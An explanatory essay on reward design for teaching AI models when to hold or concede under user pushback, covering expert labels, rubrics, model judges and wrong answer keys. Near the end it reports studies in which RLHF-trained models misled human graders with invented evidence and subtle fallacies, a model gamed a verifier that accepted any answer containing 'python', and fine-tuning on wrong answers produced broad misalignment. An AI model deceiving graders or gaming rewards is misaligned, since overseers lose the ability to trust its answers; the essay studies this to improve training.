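Suppose a 67-year-old man who mentions no heart disease asks whether to start taking daily aspirin to prevent a heart attack. The model advises against it because at his age the risk of bleeding outweighs the likely benefit. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of medical experts, has given the same advice since 2022. If the man replies that his neighbor's doctor puts everyone over 60 on aspirin, the model has no reason to change its advice. It does have a reason if he adds that he had a heart attack three years ago, since doctors usually recommend aspirin or a similar drug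 after a heart attack.

### Grades and votes from experts

Training produces far too many replies for a physician to grade each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 replies to each prompt, so one pass through their roughly 20,000 medical prompts would produce about 320,000 replies. Grading them at a minute each would take more than 5,000 hours. Developers therefore usually ask experts to label each question once and have a model grade the replies.

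Suppose five physicians read the man's original question and four would advise against aspirin, so the label is "don't start". That label still applies after the story about the neighbor, so the developer rewards the model for keeping its answer. After the man mentions his heart attack, all five physicians might recommend aspirin. If the developer reuses the first vote, the model is rewarded for ignoring the heart attack. The panel therefore needs to vote again after each challenge that adds a relevant fact, and even one such challenge per question doubles its work.

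A majority is more reliable than one expert only to the extent that the experts make different mistakes. If each physician is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6 percent of the time and a majority of five 94.2 percent. But if they all follow the same mistaken guideline in 10 percent of cases, while each is still right 80 percent of the time overall, a majority of three is right 86.9 percent of the time, and no panel, however large, can exceed 90 percent.

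Guidelines also change. In 2016 the same task force let patients in their sixties at raised risk of heart disease decide individually whether to take aspirin. A panel that voted in 2017 might therefore have produced a label that current guidance contradicts. A developer can record the date and guideline behind each label and ask for a new vote when the guideline changes. This keeps labels up to date, but it doesn't help when the current consensus is wrong.

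A label that is right in one country can also be wrong in another. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 patient consultations to Japanese medicine, then graded the same model replies against a plain translation of the original criteria and against the adapted version. The verdict changed on 17.7 percent of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3 percent when they only repeated the grading. In one case about cough syrup, changing only the product name to a Japanese one would have made the criterion penalize an accurate statement about the product's ingredients.

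### How often physicians and lawyers agree

The consultations came from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. It also includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether a model's reply met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases. Nearly every case had two graders, so any single label for a split case contradicts one of them. Even the best possible labels would therefore match only about 89 percent of the physicians' judgments. The other studies in the table found similar or somewhat better agreement.

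| Experts | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (HealthBench) | Whether a reply met a criterion | 77.5%; kappa just under 0.4, calculated from the published rates |
| Physicians in Japan (Hisada and colleagues) | Whether a reply met a criterion | 75.6%; kappa 0.51 |
| Law and finance professionals (*PRBench*) | Whether a reply met a criterion | Kappa 0.589 |
| Legal experts (*AIReg-Bench*) | Whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act | Krippendorff's alpha 0.651, a measure similar to kappa |

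Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) compared three model judges with the professionals in the third row on *PRBench*, a collection of 1,100 open-ended tasks. Two of the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.603 and 0.605. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model judge reached an average kappa of 0.589 with three legal experts. A model can therefore apply a written criterion about as consistently as a second expert would, at a small fraction of the cost. Agreement among experts, or between a model and experts, does not show that the criterion is correct. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) describes its experts' agreement as moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

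Experts seem to agree more about what a good answer should contain. In *PRBench*, an independent expert accepted 93.9 percent of the criteria as valid. Two Japanese reviewers approved 93.6 percent of the adapted criteria without changes, though approving a finished list is easier than writing one. Deciding whether a particular paragraph meets a criterion is harder, but breaking the paragraph up helps somewhat. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), agreement between legal reviewers improved by 11 percent when they scored separate points instead of giving the whole answer one grade.

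Choosing different physicians would not have reduced the variation in HealthBench grades much. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for 2.4 percent of it, and differences between criteria for 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent depended on the particular case or on chance. Some of that may be because the same physician would grade the same case differently on another occasion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread biopsies with abnormal but noncancerous cells agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. Using more graders would average out this inconsistency, but not real differences of opinion about a case.

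Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2 percent of cases with no uncertainty. In the aspirin question, for example, a physician who wonders about earlier heart attacks may grade the first answer differently from one who assumes there were none. A developer can make labels more consistent by including such facts in the question, although missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

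### Comparing a reply with an expert's answer

Once an expert has supplied a reference answer, a model can compare any number of replies with it. Ping and colleagues used this method in their medical trials. Their judge received the verified answer, the false claim and the model's replies before and after the challenge. It counted a reply as sycophantic only if the main medical claim moved toward the false one, so a model could apologize, soften its tone or add caveats without penalty.

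The same judge would need a second set of instructions before it could supply a training reward. The user in those trials was always wrong, so the judge had no category for a model that refuses a valid correction. If the stored reference for the aspirin question is "don't start" and the heart attack appears only in the user's objection, the judge may also mark a justified change of advice as capitulation.

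### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric divides the comparison into separate questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics written by experts, drafted by a model, or produced by both together. Specialists in Japan adopted a model's draft for 80.7 percent of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4 percent from scratch.

Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 7 to 20 items for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. The model marked each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. While Qwen2.5-7B trained, a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored its replies against the list. In one version, the reward was

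r = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the reply meets item *j* and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*ⱼ was 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoided pitfalls. In the other version, which generally worked better, the judge read the whole list and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

The researchers compared sources of rubrics by training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others. All rubric scores in the table use the single rating.

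| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without a reward | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The judge became much more useful once it had a reference answer or a rubric. Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer did about as well as those written by people, so experts may not need to write rubrics themselves, though they still have to supply the reference answers. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main tests, so some of the gain there could come from learning that judge's preferences. This is a weaker explanation for the gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key. Training with rubrics scored up to 7 percent higher there, in relative terms, than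 training on the judge's rating alone.

None of this training involved pushback, but a published example shows how the rubric might score a reply in a dispute. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. In the reference answer, a full correction takes 780 milliequivalents (a unit for dissolved salts), but the recommended starting dose is about 150. That starting dose is an essential item in the rubric, one of seven items with a total weight of 5.3. If the user insists on the full 780 and the model agrees, it loses the items for the dose, for explaining partial correction and for avoiding overcorrection. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.51, so the rubric penalizes capitulation. But a reply that recommends 300 and gets everything else right still earns 0.81. A grader who cares mainly about the dose would score it much lower.

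### A rubric for the aspirin dispute

A rubric written only for the first answer would fail once the man mentions his heart attack. Suppose it gives a weight of 1.0 to advising against aspirin, 0.7 to explaining the bleeding risk and 0.3 to suggesting a talk with a doctor. A model that repeats its advice after hearing about the heart attack would score 1.0, while a model that correctly changes its advice would score at most 0.5.

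The fix is to score the advice against everything the user has said so far and add two rubric items. One requires the model to concede to good evidence and name the fact that changed its advice. The other requires it to reject an unsupported claim and explain why the claim isn't enough. Only one applies to each challenge, so the judge leaves the other out of the total.

| Challenge and reply | Advice fits all the facts (1.0) | Concedes to good evidence (1.0) | Refuses an unsupported claim (1.0) | Bleeding risk and doctor (0.7 + 0.3) | Score |
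|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor's story; holds | Met | Does not apply | Met | Met | 1.00 |
| Neighbor's story; gives way | Not met | Does not apply | Not met | Met | 0.33 |
| Heart attack; concedes | Met | Met | Does not apply | Met | 1.00 |
| Heart attack; holds | Not met | Not met | Does not apply | Met | 0.33 |

This rubric favors neither holding a position nor conceding it in general, but someone still has to decide which challenges count as good evidence. That is easy in this example. It would be much harder if a lawyer cited a partly relevant precedent, and the grader would need an expert's view of that precedent.

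If the refusal item said only that the reply "does not accept the neighbor's claim", a model could pass by changing the subject. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a method for training medical models with consensus rubrics, includes an audit that looks for items a reply can satisfy by staying silent, and rewrites or drops faulty ones. The bicarbonate rubric has a related fault. Its pitfall item describes failing to mention the danger of overcorrection, but the scoring method expects pitfall items to describe good behavior.

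Existing tools come close to this kind of scoring. The grader in *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a medical training system, reads the whole conversation but scores only the latest reply, as grading a dispute requires. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) includes a 1-to-5 scale for resisting sycophancy, on which both capitulation and rigidity lower the score. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo have not yet tested how consistently people apply it, and they stress that clinicians must still supply the right answers for each case.

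### Stretching a hundred expert judgments

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, October 2026) uses a small amount of expert grading to build a reward for training a model that rewrites users' questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites as 0, 1 or 2 and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the user's meaning, and checked a judge model's scores against the experts' grades. The judge then scored new rewrites throughout training, and the reward combined its score with an automatic measure of the search results.

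A model learns nothing from a group of replies that all get the same score, and a graded reward can help because this happens less often. With a yes-or-no reward, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time fails all eight attempts in 43 percent of groups (0.9⁸). In a check before training, replies got different scores in only 6.5 percent of groups with a yes-or-no reward, compared with about 44 percent with the expert-guided reward.

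More varied scores alone did not improve retrieval. A graded reward based only on search results varied within 41.4 percent of groups, but the trained model found the answer in its top three documents 71.9 percent of the time, the same as with no rewriting. Adding the experts' criteria raised this rate to 74.0 percent. Two judge models not used in training also rated the resulting answers slightly higher.

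The test is less relevant to uncheckable questions than its title suggests. It used Natural Questions, which has stored answers, and the automatic part of the reward checked whether the documents contained them. The criteria also described good search queries, which is much simpler than describing who is right in a dispute. For pushback, physicians could grade 100 exchanges and explain why the model should have held its position or conceded in each. A judge might learn from this to give a new symptom more weight than a neighbor's opinion, but it would not learn whether aspirin is safe for a particular patient. Bansal and colleagues also warn that any blind spot in a few experts' judgments can spread through the trained model.

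### Agreement among models

Some developers use the answer that a model gives most often instead of expert grades. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a small model this way on 30 competition problems without using the stored answers. A reply that matched the majority answer earned about +1, and any other reply earned about −1. They call the majority answer "a pseudo-label rather than a guarantee of correctness". In a separate test on 300 quantitative questions, the majority answer was right only 25.9 percent of the time for Qwen3-1.7B and 33.9 percent for Qwen3-4B.

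In a dispute, this label measures the behavior that the developer wants to change. If five of eight replies to the neighbor's story give in, the majority answer is "start aspirin", and training makes giving in more likely. If the developer instead takes the vote before the challenge, the label stays at "don't start" even after the man mentions his heart attack, and the model learns to ignore what he said.

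Using a second model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model it grades. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 healthcare studies used judges from the GPT family, and 27 used no others. When such a judge grades text from another GPT model, both may miss an error they learned from the same data. Using judges from several developers reduces this problem, but their models also learn from much of the same published text, including its outdated medical advice. Experts need to check a sample of disputes to find out how often the judges are wrong together.

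### A critic trained on checkable tasks

Another approach is to train the judge on questions with checkable answers and then use it on questions without them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with its Kimi K2 model. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, the model acted as its own critic, comparing pairs of its replies against written principles. The critic first learned from examples of preferred replies. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating it with results from tasks that a verifier could score, to improve its judgment on subjective tasks.

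This design moves the transfer problem from the model to its critic. Learning from math that a conclusion needs support would help the critic reject the neighbor's story, but the critic might learn only to recognize correct algebra. Because the critic and the model it judges have the same medical knowledge, the critic could also approve a confident defense of a mistake that both make.

Some evidence suggests that judgment can carry over. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes JudgeRLVR, a judge trained only to tell right from wrong math answers. On code, logic and general reasoning, it outperformed judges trained with rewards specific to those subjects. The proposed explanation is that "correct" means the same thing in every subject. But a judge still needs knowledge of the subject to apply that standard, and much of the code and logic in such tests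 can also be checked automatically. A closer test would show a math-trained critic pairs of medical replies, one that holds its position against a challenge and one that concedes. The challenger would be right in half of the cases, and the critic would have to choose well in both halves.

### Confident replies and divided panels

Judges of all these kinds can mistake good presentation for a good answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, lists this as a common failure. In a dispute, a judge that makes this mistake would reward a model for defending its answer firmly, whether or not the answer was right. Better instructions may help. The grading prompts in *MetaRubric* (2026) require "substantive correctness, not tone" and prohibit rewarding unsupported certainty. A developer can check whether the judge follows these instructions by giving it confident and hesitant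 versions of the same reply and comparing the scores.

A divided panel raises a different problem, because there may be no single answer to defend. For a person of 55 at raised risk of heart disease, the task force leaves the decision about aspirin to the individual. Suppose three of five physicians would start it. A majority label would give the model no reward for saying "don't start", although two of the five hold that view. Rewards of 0.6 for "start" and 0.4 for "don't start" would give the minority view some credit, but the model would still get the most reward by always saying "start".

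To teach the model to report the division among physicians, the developer has to reward accurate reports of it. The developer could ask the model what share of physicians would start aspirin and subtract the squared error from the reward. If the actual share is 60 percent, answering 60 percent would bring no penalty, while answering 100 or 20 percent would bring a penalty of 0.16. The reward would therefore penalize the model for moving from 60 to 20 percent after an unsupported objection, which is a form of capitulation even though the model never gave a plain yes or no.

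Borgohain and Mariathas also recommend keeping the full spread of expert labels, but two graders per case are too few to estimate it. Disagreement among graders also doesn't reliably show which medical questions physicians disagree on. The HealthBench physicians split on 13.4 percent of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, almost the same rate as in cases with no uncertainty. They were grading a model's replies, and two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply describes the choice fairly. To find out how much experts disagree, a developer would have to ask them for their own answers.

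## How wrong labels reward defending an error

In one problem from SVAMP, a collection of school math problems, Allan brings five balloons to a park, and Jake brings six and then buys three more there. The task is to find how many balloons Jake brought. The right answer is 6, but the stored answer, or label, is 9. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found many such errors in fifteen benchmarks, including this one.

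Suppose a model adds six and three and answers 9, which matches a wrong label, and a user correctly objects that Jake bought the last three at the park. Because the verifier can only compare answers with the label, Abbasloo and Cheng's reward formula gives the model 2.4 for defending its mistake and 0.5 for accepting the correction. These are the same rewards it would get for keeping or giving up a right answer. A wrong diagnosis in an expert's answer key would have the same effect.

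The harm from a wrong label depends on who else makes the same mistake. The table shows the rewards when the label is wrong and the model's ruling on the objection agrees with its final answer.

| Model's first answer | Challenger's answer | Reward for holding | Reward for conceding | Behavior that training favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label's error | Right | 2.4 | 0.5 | Defending the error |
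| Right | The label's error | −0.5 | 1.4 | Giving up the right answer |
| A different error | Right | 0.4 | 0 | Keeping the error |
| Right | A different error | 0.4 | 0 | Keeping the right answer |

Wrong labels reward bad behavior most when the model or the challenger makes the same error as the label. In Self-Disagreement, the same model writes both the answer and the objection, so if it has the same misconception as the label, it can learn to defend a wrong answer in one exchange and to give up a correct answer in another.

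### Few wrong labels, many bad disputes

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labeled medical questions, and 50 of the labels are wrong. The model's answers match 800 of the right labels and 30 of the wrong ones. Experts then read the answers and dispute those they think are mistaken.

| Labels | Number | Model's answer matches | Experts dispute the matching answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 950 | 800 | 40, mistakenly |
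| Wrong | 50 | 30 | 24, correctly |

In all 64 of these disputes, the model gets more reward for keeping its answer, but in 24 of them (37.5 percent) that answer is wrong. This share is far higher than the 5 percent of labels that are wrong because experts object to 80 percent of the model's wrong answers that match the label and only 5 percent of its right answers. More careful experts would increase the share by disputing fewer right answers. If they disputed none, every dispute over an answer that matches the label would reward the model for defending an error.

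If someone disputed all 830 matching answers, the share would be 30 in 830, or 3.6 percent. Self-Disagreement is closer to this case because it generates an objection to every answer. A developer who collects real objections from doctors would get a share closer to 37.5 percent.

The model also gets 150 questions wrong where the label is right. If experts dispute 80 percent of those answers, training correctly rewards conceding more than defending in all 120 disputes. Across both groups, the experts make 144 valid corrections, and training penalizes the model for accepting 24 of them, or one in six.

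The result would be different if the wrong labels were random. Suppose each question has four options and the model is right 84 percent of the time, as it is on the questions with right labels. It would then get about 8 of the 50 mislabeled questions wrong, and its wrong answer would match the label on about 3 of them. Experts would dispute about 2 of those 3, so only about 5 percent of the disputes over matching answers would reward defending an error. The labels would have the same error rate as before, but the model would rarely make the same mistakes as the labels.

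### A threshold for noisy rewards

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error a verifier can make before training goes wrong. Their measure is

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of the theory, *p* changes at the rate

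d*p*/d*t* = −η(J/σ)*p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, errors become rarer. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, errors take over. A lower positive J only slows training, so a noisy verifier should lead to the same final accuracy as a perfect one, given enough time.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on Python problems with randomly corrupted verdicts. Accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero. But training did not run long enough for the noise to be harmless. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 percent with clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 percent when most errors were correct answers marked wrong, and 14.6 percent when most were wrong answers marked correct.

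This theory assumes random errors, but a fixed wrong label has a different effect, which we can see by applying the formula to each question separately. If a verifier flips 5 percent of its verdicts at random, J is 0.9 on every question and the model improves on all of them. If instead 5 percent of the labels are wrong, J is 1 on the correctly labeled questions but negative on the mislabeled ones, where the verifier rejects every right answer. If half of the model's wrong answers to a mislabeled question match the label, J is −0.5 on that question. The model should therefore get worse on the mislabeled questions, and more training won't help.

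A wrong label has the most influence on questions where the model gives the correct answer half the time and the label's wrong answer the other half, because the factor *p*²(1 − *p*)² is largest there. Developers often select such questions on purpose. Abbasloo and Cheng's difficulty filter would also keep a mislabeled question if the model often gave the label's wrong answer. If the model never gives that answer, none of its answers earn a reward, so there is nothing to reinforce.

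### Errors with a pattern

Training on a few mislabeled questions matters mainly if it also makes the model worse on other questions. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on 40 percent of math questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on the MATH-500 competition problems, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. The wrong answers it was rewarded for probably had little in common, while the right answers to the other 60 percent of questions relied on the same mathematics. Tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent of questions had reversed rewards.

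Real labels often contain errors that have something in common. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that many wrong labels in GSM8K come from misreading "constant rate". They are calculated as if depreciation and percentage growth removed or added the same amount each year. A model rewarded for defending several of these answers could learn to defend the misconception on new questions too. In medicine, an outdated guideline could have the same effect by putting one mistake into the labels of every question that depends on it.

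A second result in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis shows that the accuracy of rewards depends heavily on whether a model's wrong answers match the wrong labels. When a model trained on its own majority answers, only 37 percent of those labels were right at the start, but 92 percent of the rewards were. Most of the model's wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer, so the verifier correctly rejected them. This can change as the model's answers become more consistent. In another run with majority labels, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 training steps while the model's reward kept rising.

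### Training a model on its own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026) tested shared errors directly in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems labeled with the model's own wrong answers. Shao and colleagues had earlier used these labels and found that a model trained on them came within 5 percent of one trained on correct labels, which suggested that label quality hardly mattered.

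Zhu and Kang found that eight of the supposedly wrong labels in a sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognize an equivalent form of the answer. They used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, then removed any "wrong" label that matched one, which cut 16.4 percent of the data and left 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 verdicts by hand and found no errors.

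| Training labels | Result |
|---|---|
| All wrong, from the model's own errors | 8.5 to 10.0 points below training on right labels |
| No labels, with a reward for putting the answer in a box | About the same as all-wrong labels, or better |
| Random numbers | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model |
| 10 percent wrong | 1.5 points below training on right labels |

The model earned 149 percent more reward when its own wrong answers were used as labels than when the labels were right, because it already tended to give those answers. Its answers also became less varied, and its reasoning was 5 to 24 percent shorter than that of models trained on right labels. When Zhu and Kang let the models try each problem several times, the one trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than before training. They call this a "confirmation bias loop".

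Random labels reduced accuracy more than labels that matched the model's own errors. This complicates the idea that shared errors are worse, though that idea is about which answers the model is rewarded for defending. A random number will rarely match any answer the model gives, so it gives the model little practice in defending a particular mistake, even if training on it greatly reduces accuracy in math. Training on a shared error can leave accuracy fairly high and still make the model more confident in its wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show how firmly the model would have defended its answers, because nobody disputed them.

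Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms on data with half the labels wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct labels. One of them was designed to correct for noise and was given the true error rate, but it assumes that the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the question.

### Whether any reward will do

The study by Shao and colleagues is part of a wider dispute over whether rewards need to be accurate. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, not far short of the 29.1 points from correct rewards. If that held generally, developers would not need to worry about wrong labels in medicine or law.

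The gains from random rewards don't seem to hold generally. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the original gains largely vanished on problems from AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers disagree about what caused those gains. One explanation is that clipping, the part of the algorithm that limits each update, favored habits the model already had, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group found gains in some models outside the Qwen family and argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain them.

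All three explanations concern what the model already knew before training. None suggests that a random reward could teach it which objections to accept, so the gains are a poor reason to tolerate wrong labels in training on disputes.

### Wrong labels in medicine

The closest medical experiment is in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines MedCalc-Bench, which tests how well models calculate standard clinical scores from patients' notes. To produce the benchmark's labels, GPT-4 read the notes and scripts did the arithmetic. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused hemoglobin with albumin. One script double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness.

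Ye and colleagues had five copies of an AI agent recompute each score without seeing the original label. They kept an answer as the new label when at least four copies agreed, or when three agreed and another was very close. By this test, at least 27 percent of the 1,047 test labels were wrong or were for scores that the notes could not support. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed scores themselves. They agreed with the new labels in 37 cases and with the original ones in 10.

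The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 cases, one with the original labels and one with the recomputed labels. Both copies started at 28 percent on the 50 cases that physicians had scored. Late in training, the copy trained on original labels averaged 38.4 percent on those cases, and the copy trained on recomputed labels averaged 51.9 percent. On all 887 test cases with a recomputed label, the first copy scored 62.6 percent and the second scored 71.4 percent.

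Training on flawed labels therefore still helped, but much less than it could have. The 50 cases exaggerate the difference because the researchers chose cases where the disagreement was large. Also, only one physician scored each case. Still, a doctor who told the first model that it had counted part of a coma score twice might be correcting a habit that training had rewarded.

### How often answer keys are wrong

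The recheck of MMLU by Gema and colleagues gives the best comparison across subjects. They estimate that 1.42 percent of all MMLU labels are wrong, but the counts per 100 questions vary greatly by subject.

| Subject | Wrong label | Several right answers | Any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 33 | 4 | 57 |
| College chemistry | 21 | 0 | 25 |
| Abstract algebra | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Professional law | 2 | 11 | 18 |
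| Formal logic | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| High school European history | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| High school mathematics | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Professional medicine | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| High school US history | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These error counts aren't consistently higher in subjects without an automatic check. Professional medicine had no errors in 100 questions, fewer than abstract algebra, although its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. In law, the main problem is questions with more than one right answer, and many questions assume US law without saying so. A user who correctly cited another country's law could lose the dispute even though the label is right for the United States.

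Many of the virology errors look like copying mistakes, and strong models mostly don't give the same wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60 percent on virology overall but 91 percent on the questions without flaws. A subject with a high error rate can therefore be less dangerous than one with a few plausible errors that models also make.

Checks of other datasets found wrong-label rates from about 1 to over 60 percent. *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong labels and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 GSM8K problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, found two wrong labels in a 28-question high school exam and none in a college exam or a doctoral exam. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, an emergency physician gave 241 verdicts on the reference answers. The physician judged the answer wrong in 29.5 percent of these verdicts and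 in need of revision in another 19.5 percent.

The highest error rate comes from programming. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that asks models to turn questions into database queries. A program can check a model's query by comparing its result with that of a stored query, but the person who wrote the stored query may have misunderstood the question. Five base models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the uncorrected examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

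Errors also spread from one dataset to another. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong labels to older collections such as GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, which later benchmarks had copied without checking. Abbasloo and Cheng took some of their training questions from MMLU-Pro.

A model may learn an error from mislabeled data. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78 percent of the wrong labels they detected in preference tests, while similar models agreed with 38 percent. Skywork's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets, which may have included the errors. If a developer used this reward model to judge disputes, it might reward the same mistakes.

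### Wrong answers that a model does not believe

A model can also learn errors it wouldn't otherwise make if it is trained to imitate them. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of error, from small slips to nonsense such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked the model unrelated questions and measured how often its replies were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or deceptive.

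The model gave misaligned replies 4 percent of the time after training on slightly wrong mathematics, and over 60 percent of the time after training on the most absurd mathematics. The more strongly it had disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned it became. It gave wrong answers in conversation but still assigned higher probability to the right ones on multiple-choice questions.

How the training data presented an error also mattered. The researchers taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events, using two datasets for each. One came from telling the model to assert the false version, and the other described a world in which it was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because the model came to believe the story.

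This is almost the reverse of the danger in disputes, where a wrong label does most harm when the model already believes it. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, whereas reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model produces itself, so it would seldom reinforce an error the model finds absurd. The study also included no disputes, and its most alarming figure comes from answers far stranger than a typical mistake in an exam's answer key. Such a mistake would look more like the slips that led to the 4 percent figure.

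The result is more relevant to methods such as Pressure-Tune, which train a model to imitate written defenses of an answer. If the stored answer is wrong and conflicts with what the model has already learned, each of those examples trains the model to argue for it anyway.

### When a good defense creates the wrong label

The model's arguments can persuade a person who grades the exchange, but they can't change a stored label. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) demonstrates this kind of persuasion. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for replies that people are likely to approve. In a study with 150 hours of human evaluation, this training made evaluators approve the model's wrong answers more often without making the model better at its tasks. On question-answering tasks, the model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented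 evidence and with arguments containing subtle logical errors.

The researchers used a common kind of reward and did not intend to make the model deceptive. In a dispute about a rare drug interaction, an expert who can't check a claim may accept a fluent explanation, and that acceptance becomes the label.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the most damaging verifier errors are those a model can learn to trigger. They describe an arithmetic experiment in which the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound verifier. A convincing false argument is harder to produce than a single word, but a model that finds one reliable way to persuade its graders can use it in every subject.

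### What each remedy can fix

Developers have several ways to limit the harm from wrong labels, but each works on a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal penalties | A general lean toward holding or conceding | The wrong label |
| Weighting by agreement | Some of the influence of labels that divided the experts | Mistakes that most experts share |
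| Dropping divided questions | All of the influence of those labels | Mistakes that most experts share, and no practice on hard cases |
| Rechecking disputed answers | Wrong labels that someone noticed | Wrong labels that nobody disputed |

**Unequal penalties** help the least. When the model makes the same error as the label, the verifier marks its answer right, so the penalty for stubbornness never applies, however large. Removing the penalty for capitulation would raise the reward for accepting the correction from 0.5 to 1.0, but refusing it would still earn 2.4. A developer could add a bonus of more than 1.4 for conceding, but the model would then also earn more by giving up its right answers in the other 40 disputes.

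**Weighting by agreement** has an effect only if the developer applies the weight after the algorithm standardizes the rewards within each group. For example, suppose a label won by three votes to two and the developer gives it a weight of 0.2. Multiplying rewards of 2.4 and 0.5 by that weight gives 0.48 and 0.10, but standardizing turns either pair into +1 and −1.

Some evidence favors weighting labels over removing them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a tool checked the answers that a model proposed as its own labels. Only 25 to 39 percent of the answers the tool accepted were right. Using the tool's verdicts as weights still beat an ordinary majority vote on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while using them to discard answers made results worse. The study did not use expert panels, and a unanimous mistake would keep its full weight under either approach.

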